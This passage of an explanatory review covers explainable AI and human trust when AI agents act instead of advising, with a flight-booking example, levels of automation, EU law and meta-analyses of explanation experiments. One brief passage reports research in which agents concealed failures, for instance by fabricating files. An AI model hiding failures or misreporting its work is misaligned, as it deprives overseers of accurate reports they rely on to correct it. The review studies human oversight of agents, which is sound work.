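# Explanation and human trust when AI agents act instead of advising

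## From AI that advises to AI that acts

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output. The field developed around *advisory systems*, which give a prediction or recommendation and leave a person to decide and act. For example, software marks a scan as suspicious, and a doctor decides what to do about it. Companies now also sell *acting agents*, which choose and carry out actions themselves, usually several in a row, to reach a goal set by a person. In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) point out that researchers have discussed transparency at length for systems that support decisions, but its role for autonomous agents remains largely unexplored.

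A traveller wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo on a Friday in March for less than €300. One AI assistant suggests a flight, and another buys one. Even if both search and rank the fares in the same way and choose the same flight, only the first leaves the traveller to decide whether to buy it.

The advisory assistant tells the traveller its choice before the ticket is bought, so a reason such as "cheapest direct flight that lands before 22:00" can still change the outcome. With the buying assistant, the traveller may learn of the choice from a confirmation email. The same reason then explains a completed purchase, and what the traveller can do in response depends largely on the airline's refund policy.

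The buying assistant also has to decide many things the traveller never mentioned, such as whether to pay for a bag, whether fifty minutes is enough for a connection, which website to use, which stored card to charge, and whether to buy insurance. A traveller who takes advice and then books by hand meets most of these questions on the booking form, though an adviser also hides some choices by leaving out the fares it ranked lower. The assistant can get any of these hidden choices wrong. Suppose a booking takes twenty steps and the assistant gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors were independent and nobody repaired them, it would get the whole booking right only about two times in three. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, add that early mistakes compound. A misread date in the second step spoils the eighteen that follow, however well the assistant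 carries them out.

Responsibility is also less clear when an AI acts instead of advising. A traveller who follows bad advice still books the flight themselves. If an assistant buys a ticket for the wrong Friday, the blame could fall on the traveller for a vague instruction, on the company that sells the assistant, on the developer of the underlying model, or on a travel site with a confusing calendar. Some products split the work among several sub-agents and outside tools, and Jang and Sundar expect their users to have trouble telling which part produced the outcome.

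### Levels of automation

Engineers had terms for these differences long before chatbots could buy flights. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that a machine can perform: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. Both flight assistants automate the gathering and analysis almost completely. The advisory assistant also does part of the choosing, by recommending a flight, while the buying assistant chooses the flight and buys it.

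The choice and the action also have a ten-level scale, which Sheridan first drew up with William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the machine gives no help. The table applies the other levels to the flight.

| Level | What the assistant does | What the traveller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Lists the available flights, or narrows them to a few | Choose among them, or look elsewhere |
| 4 | Suggests one flight | Book it or ignore it |
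| 5 | Prepares the purchase and completes it if the traveller approves | Refuse before the purchase |
| 6 | Announces the purchase and completes it after a set time | Veto it, if they see the message in time |
| 7 | Buys the ticket, then reports | Cancel, if the fare allows |
| 8–9 | Buys the ticket and reports only on request, or only when its own rules call for a report | Cancel, if they find out |
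| 10 | Buys, changes and cancels tickets without reporting | Nothing within the system |

A system's *level of autonomy* is how much it does before a person must approve, and whether the person can stop or undo it. The scale captures this reasonably well but leaves out the stakes, so an assistant with a €100 limit and one with the company credit card can sit on the same row. A higher row also doesn't always mean less control. A level 7 assistant that buys tickets with free cancellation for a day may protect the traveller better than a level 5 assistant whose approval button the traveller presses without reading. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Here, the traveller changes from a shopper to a supervisor, who approves beforehand, watches during the run or checks afterwards.

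### Language-model agents, plans and traces

Autopilots and warehouse robots also act, but most of the agents that office workers and consumers meet in late 2026 are *language-model agents*, built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. A language model can only produce text by itself, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser, a folder of files or a program that runs code. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools, then writes a request, such as a search for flights on a given date. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next request. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished, or a person or a preset limit stops it.

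Such agents are now ordinary products for programming, office work, browsing and shopping. ChatGPT's Agent mode, which Jang and Sundar use as their example, shows its steps as they happen and gives the user one button to pause the run and another to take over the browser. Jang and Sundar complain that users cannot correct the agent during a run without stopping it or doing the work themselves.

A *plan* is the list of steps an agent proposes before it acts. For the flight, it might take five lines: search three sites, discard anything above €300, prefer direct flights, choose the cheapest, pay. A *trace* is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons, which a user can see during or after the run. The trace of the same purchase may fill several screens. It can also differ from the plan. If the cheapest fare sells out between the search and the payment, the agent has to improvise,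 and its new steps are not covered by the traveller's approval of the plan.

*Transparency* means showing what a system is doing, has done or is about to do. An *explanation* is an account of why the system gave an output or took an action. A trace that lists every page the assistant opened provides transparency but may still leave the traveller wondering why it picked a 6 a.m. departure. The trace could also include the model's stated reasons, but the model generates these in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in the process guarantees that they are true. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation gives the factors that actually produced the output or action. A series of actions is also harder to explain than a single recommendation, because a reason for one step often lies in an earlier one.

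### Trust, reliance and delegation

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". An agent here is a person or machine that acts on the world on someone's behalf, so the definition suits the buying assistant at least as well as the advisory one. Their opening examples are also about machines that act. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over while it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See call the pilots' and crew's failures misuse and the mill operators'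 disuse, terms they take from earlier work on automation.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of following an advisory system's advice or letting an agent's action stand. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. A traveller may distrust the flight assistant and let a purchase stand because their phone was off during the ten minutes for a veto. Another may trust it and still book by hand because that is quicker than typing in passport details for it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a worse measure of reliance than a record of what people did.

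Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a rival definition in 1995, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The model in *Trust Us* reconciles the two definitions. In it, a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. A traveller might let an assistant buy a €60 ticket but not a €1,800 one, even with the same opinion of the assistant in both cases. It therefore helps to keep attitude and behaviour apart when comparing studies, because a change in the stakes can alter what people do without changing their opinion of the system.

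People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They also ask how finely trust reflects differences in capability and whether it is specific to particular functions. For example, a traveller might sensibly trust the assistant to compare prices but not rely on it for connection times.

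*Calibrated reliance*, the behavioural counterpart, means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting advice or actions that are wrong. Suppose the assistant makes twenty purchases, of which nineteen are fine and one is for the wrong month. A traveller who lets all twenty stand has done well on average but has shown no ability to tell good purchases from bad. People can reject advice by ignoring it, but rejecting an agent's action takes a veto, a stop button or a refund. At the top of the scale none of these exists, so an experimenter cannot measure calibrated reliance there.

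*Delegation* means handing a decision or task to a system, which then handles it without the person making any further choices. The traveller decides whether to delegate before the assistant has chosen a flight, so an explanation of why it chose a particular fare comes too late to inform that decision. It would help the traveller to have some idea of how the assistant usually behaves and where it tends to fail. *Acceptance* is a broader term for the willingness to use a system or to let it decide. People tend to accept systems that decide less readily than systems that advise.

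### What explanation is for

The company that sells the flight assistant wants customers to accept it, so it would like a short, friendly reason beside each purchase. A researcher in Lee and See's tradition wants calibrated reliance, which sometimes requires an explanation that lowers trust. For example, "The site did not show whether this fare includes a bag" should prompt the traveller to check. Someone looking for an error, such as a developer or a traveller with two charges on one card, needs the tedious detail that the friendly version leaves out.

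Explanation also helps establish who is responsible after harm has occurred. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people cannot challenge a wrong or discriminatory decision on credit, insurance or housing if they do not know why it went against them. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, likewise argues in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

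An explanation that serves one of these purposes can undermine another. A fluent explanation may persuade a traveller to accept the wrong ticket as easily as the right one. Jang and Sundar describe a version of this problem that is specific to agents. Users who learn that several specialised sub-agents worked on a task and agreed may treat the agreement as evidence, although the sub-agents may all share one faulty assumption. They also think that ChatGPT's Agent mode displays more steps than people can review, and that this burden may make users less inclined to supervise at all. Their position paper reports no new experiment, so this plausible worry still needs testing. Showing a plan on an approval screen lets the traveller catch mistakes, but it also gives the company a defence if the traveller misses one.

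### Legal duties

European Union law already requires some of this. The AI Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, guard against over-reliance, override their output and stop them. *Article 86*, also published by the Commission, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only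 in December 2027, and it is unclear how far people can use the right before then. Data-protection law has a separate rule on significant decisions made by a machine alone. It generally bans them, with exceptions that include contractual necessity and explicit consent, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. The Commission has proposed loosening the ban, but an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The talks needed to make the proposal law were still to come, and the existing ban stands.

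Little of this applies to the traveller, because buying plane tickets is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* places agents under the general rules for AI systems and models, not in a category of their own. Since 2 August 2026, those rules have included transparency requirements for systems that deal directly with people, so a company must let the traveller know that the assistant is an AI. The Act does not require the company to explain why the assistant chose the 6 a.m. flight.

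## What theory says an explanation of an action must contain

Researchers designed most explainable AI methods for systems that produce one output at a time. Feature attribution, for example, scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. For the 6 a.m. flight, it might show that price influenced the assistant's click on the fare more than departure time did. Baier, Keane and colleagues object in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) that such an explanation does not show how an action serves the agent's long-term goal, or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

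### One decision and a series of decisions

Baier and colleagues study agents that make a series of related decisions. Each decision may depend on earlier ones, on what the agent observes now and on what it expects to happen later, so the reason for one step can lie in a later step. Suppose the assistant books a hotel room near Lisbon airport before it buys any ticket. This looks like a mistake unless the traveller knows that the only direct flight under €300 leaves at 6 a.m. and that no train reaches the airport in time. Planning software can record the connection as a causal link, meaning that one action creates a condition that a later action needs.

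Even experts can miss such connections. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2025), the report of a 2024 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a mistake at first but later turned out to have led to the program's victory.

Unlike a system that labels images, an agent has to carry out its decision after making it, and circumstances can change in the meantime. If the cheapest fare sells out, a full explanation has to cover why the assistant gave up its first plan and why it chose the replacement. The purchase may also have effects that the assistant never considered, such as a fraud alert that blocks the traveller's card. The assistant had no reason for blocking the card, so the traveller needs to know what it overlooked. Baier and colleagues list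 both problems as open questions.

In one account, an agent may have to explain its decision sequence, its algorithm and its environment. The decision sequence includes the actions, the alternatives, the goals and whatever influenced them, such as the user's instructions. The algorithm is the procedure that produces the decisions, and explaining it mainly helps technical users. The environment is the world as the agent represents it, including any mismatch with the real world.

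This division is useful when something goes wrong, such as when the traveller receives a ticket for the wrong day. The assistant may have taken "next Friday" to mean the Friday two days away. That is a fault in the decision sequence, and the traveller can prevent it with a clearer request. Or the assistant may have been wrong about its environment and typed 6 March as 06/03 into an American website, where that means 3 June. Or its language model may tend to lose details in long inputs, which is a fault in the algorithm that only the developer can fix.

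Specialists drew up this classification through discussion, and it does not show that travellers would do better with all three kinds of explanation. It also draws heavily on research into planning software and robots, many of which have an explicit model of their task. Such systems store their goals and causal links as data that a program can read out. A language-model agent usually has no such data because its plan exists only as text.

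### When to explain

An agent can treat explaining as another action, so it also has to choose when to explain. In Baier and colleagues' seminar report, a working group proposes that systems should volunteer explanations only when the benefit outweighs the burden, which includes the reader's mental effort. One strong case for explaining before acting is a "critical decision point", where the possible outcomes differ greatly or the agent cannot go back. Paying for a non-refundable ticket is such a point, unlike searching a third website. The group also considered explaining choices between nearly equal options, so that the agent seems less arbitrary. However, planning software often breaks such ties arbitrarily, in which case any reason it gave would be made up.

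After an action, surprise is the natural trigger for an explanation. Software can often detect a surprising outcome, for example when its estimate of how well the task is going suddenly drops. Detecting behaviour that surprises the user is much harder because it requires knowing what the user expected, which the working group doubted was feasible. Many systems wait for the user to ask, but questions can be ambiguous. "Why 6 a.m.?" may mean "why not 9 a.m.?", "why not the evening before?" or "why didn't you ask me first?", and each needs a different answer.

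### Beliefs, desires and intentions

People usually explain one another's actions by what the person wanted, believed and intended. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites de Graaf and Malle's 2017 argument that people will expect the same kind of explanation from machines because they assign human-like traits to them. The flight assistant might say that it bought the 6 a.m. flight because it wanted to stay below €300 and believed that no later direct flight was that cheap.

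Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, found some support for this idea. They collected more than 1,300 explanations of driving behaviour in 14 scenarios. How far an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose was the best predictor of how good and trustworthy participants found it. Explanations seemed equally purposeful and equally good whether a person or a computer was driving. These ratings are only opinions, though, so participants might rate an explanation highly even if the purpose it gives is false.

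Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, turn the idea into a specification. Their example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission and then attends a debriefing. "Explainable agency" requires that the robot can:

- explain the choices in its plan, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each
- report what it did, in more or less detail
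- explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted
- put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

To explain its actions later, the robot has to record its options and reasons at the time, in a memory it can search. Langley and colleagues think this is much harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a recommender system does. They also suggest that a good test of success is whether people can predict the agent's behaviour after talking to it.

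Researchers can also infer intentions from behaviour. In *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a self-driving car brakes sharply when another vehicle cuts into its path, and the explanation is that the car had a strong intention to avoid a collision. The strength of an intention here is the probability that the car, from its present situation, will reach a desired situation and perform the desired action there. Montese notes that this definition mixes up how much the car "wants" something with how easy it is to get. A probability of 0.9 may mean that the car steers towards the goal, or that almost any action would lead there. The proposed remedy is to calculate the highest probability the car could achieve if it chose every action to reach that goal. An actual value of 0.3 suggests that the car has other priorities if the maximum is 0.95, but that it is doing nearly all it can in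 a bad situation if the maximum is 0.35.

All these accounts risk crediting a system with reasons it does not have. The assistant may have bought the 6 a.m. ticket because it came first in the list, and "I wanted to save you money" would then be false. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts that such explanations may not describe a system's inner workings but defends them. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Zerilli thinks it reasonable to treat a machine as if it had beliefs and desires, provided that this helps people predict what it does. People likewise accept town councillors' reasons for a height limit on buildings without examining their brains. Zerilli also mentions an American tool that used 137 variables to estimate the risk that offenders would commit another crime. Age and the number of previous convictions were enough to predict its results.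 An explanation that cites only those two gives a prisoner something to contest, even though it doesn't describe the calculation.

The defence assumes that the machine is honest. Zerilli had in mind networks that score prisoners or loan applicants, and considered them too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption was reasonable for those networks but is not safe for language-model agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. Montese also questions whether models that learn to predict the next word can supply reliable reasons at all. The training method alone doesn't settle that question, but experiments might.

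Prediction still works as a test of stated reasons. An assistant that says it puts price first should switch to the 9 a.m. flight when that flight becomes €20 cheaper. A traveller who makes one purchase cannot check this, but the company that sells the assistant could check it on thousands of bookings.

### Three types for language-model agents

Jang and Sundar propose three types of explanation for agents that run long tasks, often with several sub-agents. The table applies them to the flight.

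| Type | What the traveller would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Action-process | How the assistant understood the request, which steps it planned and took, and which tool or sub-agent carried out each | Above all before the run, as a plan |
| Uncertainty | What the assistant assumed, which sources it relied on and where the result is most likely to be wrong | During or after the run |
| Coordination | How the sub-agents divided the work, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements | Ideally before the run |

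Action-process explanations should help users work out which part of the system did what. Jang and Sundar would label each step with the agent's role, such as "Curator" for selecting information from websites, so users know what kind of mistake to look for. Coordination explanations should keep users from placing too much trust in agreement among sub-agents, for instance by showing that they all read the same outdated page.

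Uncertainty explanations can cover only the uncertainty that the assistant detects. The assistant can report that it guessed whether the traveller wanted to check a bag. But if it misread the date, it will probably treat the wrong date as fact and report no uncertainty about it.

Jang and Sundar suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when, to avoid overwhelming them. In support, they cite an experiment in which people felt more in control when they could adjust the tone and length of a chatbot's answers. But users can feel in control and still miss an error, and a first-time user can hardly know which explanation will matter.

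### The ironies of automation

An explanation is useful only to someone with the time, attention and skill to use it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to think that automation removes such people. The paper is about industrial plants and cockpits where machines did the routine work while people watched and took over in emergencies.

Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time the machine fails, when the job is hardest. Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time. Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Having operators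 keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge argued that a person cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time, because companies install the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The person can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If a person must follow the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Bainbridge also wondered whether operators would learn less about a process from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking. If so, the explanation that is easiest to read may not be the best preparation for an emergency.

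In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users face a stream of plans, tool calls and requests for approval, and eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Over time, people who delegate a task may also lose the expertise they need to judge it.

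Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They think better explanations are necessary but not enough, because using an explanation requires the same abilities that heavy use of agents weakens. Their remedies include asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and having people regularly do the work unaided.

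Both papers make testable predictions. Supervisors should catch a smaller share of errors late in a session than at the start, and a smaller share when errors are rare. After months of supervising, they should perform the task worse on their own than colleagues who kept doing it. On Mitchell and colleagues' account, an explanation should also help a fresh and skilled reviewer more than a tired or deskilled one. A long trial would count heavily against these arguments if supervisors kept both their detection rate and their skills, or if good explanations alone were enough to preserve them.

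Faster approvals would prove little, because people have good reason to check less when an agent makes fewer mistakes. Planting errors and seeing whether people catch them is a better test, although Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a machine if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

The evidence in the two papers is uneven. Bainbridge reports one study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people did better by hand on a single control task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so their claim about long-term loss of skill is less well supported than their claim about fatigue. They answer the objection that people will adapt,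 as they did to search engines, with a forecast that may be right. They expect agents to be different because agents act, whereas search engines only return results, and because agents are improving too fast.

Bainbridge's emergencies also only partly resemble the situations many agents work in. An aircraft has to keep flying while the crew works out what is wrong, whereas a programmer can pause a coding agent and read for an hour. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure.

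### What reading an explanation is worth

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, connects the timing of an explanation to the abilities of its reader. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that reading the explanation reveals the error, *r* the share of the loss that the reader can still avoid, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of reading. The average value of reading is then:

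*p* × *d* × *r* × *L* − *c*

Suppose the assistant gets one purchase in twenty wrong (*p* = 0.05), a wrong purchase costs €200, and the traveller can still prevent the whole loss (*r* = 1). Before the cost of reading, an explanation that reveals 30% of errors saves an average of €3 per purchase, and one that reveals 60% saves €6, so the improvement is worth €3. If half the loss can no longer be prevented, the savings fall to €1.50 and €3, and the improvement is worth only €1.50. In that case, a reading cost of €2 makes the weaker explanation no longer worth reading, while the better one still saves €1 overall.

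This favours explanations before an action, but less strongly than it first appears. Before the run, the traveller can avoid the whole loss, but the plan may not contain the error yet. The assistant may plan to "choose the cheapest direct flight" and only later type in the wrong date. A confirmation email shows that date, so *d* may be twice as high after the booking. A plan that reveals 30% of errors when the whole loss is avoidable is worth the same as a report that reveals 60% when only half is. The best time to explain may be just before payment, when the assistant has settled the date, fare and baggage but has not yet spent the money. This is also a critical decision point in the Dagstuhl group's sense. But if the assistant stops for approval at every step, the traveller has more to read and reads it less attentively.

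A more accurate assistant gives the traveller less reason to read. If it gets only one purchase in two hundred wrong, even the better explanation saves 60 cents per purchase, which is less than the €2 it costs to read, so it is sensible for the traveller to stop reading as long as the stakes stay the same. If the traveller then delegates company bookings on which a mistake would cost €20,000, the saving would rise to €60 if *d* were unchanged. But if Bainbridge and Mitchell and colleagues are right, *d* will have fallen because the traveller is out of practice.

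The model leaves out false alarms. If the explanation also leads the traveller to cancel 2% of correct purchases, and each cancellation costs €20, the loss is about 40 cents per purchase, or two thirds of the 60 cents saved with the more reliable assistant. The model also covers only the current purchase. Once the traveller has a ticket for the wrong day and cannot recover the money, *r* is zero and no explanation can help with that ticket. But the traveller may still want to know what went wrong before letting the assistant book the return flight.

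## Experiments on explained advice

Experiments can measure whether explanations help people catch errors. Most have used systems that give advice, but some of their findings may also hold for agents that act.

### The standard experiment

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. For each car, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. These explanations were assigned at random, so a large difference between the two groups would probably be due to them.

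Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty asked participants to answer before seeing the advice. Without that first answer, an experimenter can't tell whether a person who agrees with the AI followed it or already thought the same. The most informative cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right.

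| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rejected bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice caused a mistake |

Two measures summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows in which the person switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows in which the person keeps the right answer. Calibrated reliance requires a high score on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and someone who never changes their answer gets the reverse scores.

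Sixteen of the 22 studies reported a cruder measure, the share of final answers that were right, which can hide a change in how much people rely on the AI. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, people follow 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and end up with 66 right answers. Explanations make the AI more persuasive, so people follow 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Their score rises to 70, although they catch fewer of the AI's errors. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower their score from 60 to 55. The result of such an experiment therefore depends partly on how accurate the experimenter made the AI.

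### Why trust ratings and behaviour diverge

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Matschak and colleagues, for example, asked participants after the twelve cars how far they agreed that the AI was competent at estimating car prices. The answer describes the system as a whole, but relying on it well means following it in some cases and not in others. Two people who both give the AI six out of seven may still differ in that one follows it on every car and the other only when its reasons make sense.

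Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies of risky decisions, found that when reported trust fell after an error, reliance did not consistently fall to a similar degree. Few of the studies measured what people did after the system's performance got worse.

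Performance can also improve without much change in trust. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 works on decision support, describes an experiment on aligning medical images. People judged the alignments more accurately with AI support than without it, while their trust stayed about the same.

This limits what one can learn from the largest synthesis on trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. The average is clearly above zero (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22), but results differed a lot between studies.

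Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other thirty used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation therefore mostly reflects how people feel about explained systems, and is little evidence of whether they reject wrong advice. It may not show that explanations cause trust, because someone who likes a system may call it both clearer and more trustworthy. The pool also mixes different kinds of research, including 17 studies on data governance and ethics.

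### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most syntheses of performance studies report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation and corrected for small samples. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) uses it to pool 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options.

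People who received explained advice did much better than people who worked without help (*g* = 0.52, about 4,589 participants), but that gain includes the effect of the advice itself. They did only slightly better than people who received AI advice without an explanation (*g* = 0.09, 7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person with unexplained advice about 53% of the time, and a randomly chosen person without help about 64% of the time.

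Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, which could easily be chance, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Common problems included unclear random assignment and the removal of participants after the experiment had begun. Without the high-risk studies, the gain was 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that score the features behind an answer, show similar examples or describe what would have changed the result.

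Haag measured the share of right decisions, so an average effect near zero could hide larger effects in opposite directions. For example, explanations could lead more people to follow right advice and also more people to follow wrong advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It tested for synergy, which it defines as a person and an AI together doing better than either does alone. People did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.64), though there were signs that journals had favoured studies with this result. The combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

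Much depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same experimental set-up led to opposite results:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
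| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. This could matter for supervising agents, since someone who delegates a task because the agent does it better may struggle to correct it. But they are from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker, and over 95% of the systems studied left the final decision to a person.

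Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy between experiments with explanations and those without. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the two groups of experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Still, both analyses found that explanations added little on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

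### Outcome feedback

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that Vaccaro and colleagues' result is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. Without outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer after each case, someone can read thirty explanations and never find out which ones came with wrong advice.

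Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' synthesis. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. The table gives the average synergy, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
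| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The −0.31 means that people with explained advice did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. It doesn't show that they did worse than they would have without explanations. The 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. The evidence is stronger that feedback and synergy went together when there were explanations. In studies with explanations, the estimated difference between those with and without feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

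None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks, or AI systems whose mistakes were easier to recognise. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the pattern remained, but unrecorded differences could still explain it. Their conclusion that explanations increase synergy *only* when people can learn from feedback is plausible, but the data don't establish it.

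Outside that set of papers, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, did assign both feedback and explanations at random. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating. They then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

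(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Feedback increased the weight of advice, meaning how far people moved their estimates toward the AI's, while explanations had no robust effect on it. Neither improved accuracy much. Exploratory analyses suggested that feedback led some people to overshoot the AI's estimate and others to move away from it. People who had followed bad advice on one couple relied on the AI less afterwards and often went against it.

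The experiments show that feedback can change reliance without making it much better calibrated. But they are not a very favourable test of Berger and colleagues' idea, because participants saw only twelve couples, and whether two people want to meet again depends on many things that questionnaires don't record. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when outcomes are noisy. A better test would assign feedback and explanations at random in a longer task in which the AI makes recognisable kinds of mistakes.

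### Persuasion, effort and the cost of checking

Explanations can increase overreliance by making an answer sound well founded. Samu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju in which people judged loan applications and could discuss the AI's advice with a chatbot. Conversational explanations increased both trust and overreliance, especially when the explanations were fluent and sounded human. Participants also did worse on an objective test of their understanding of which features mattered.

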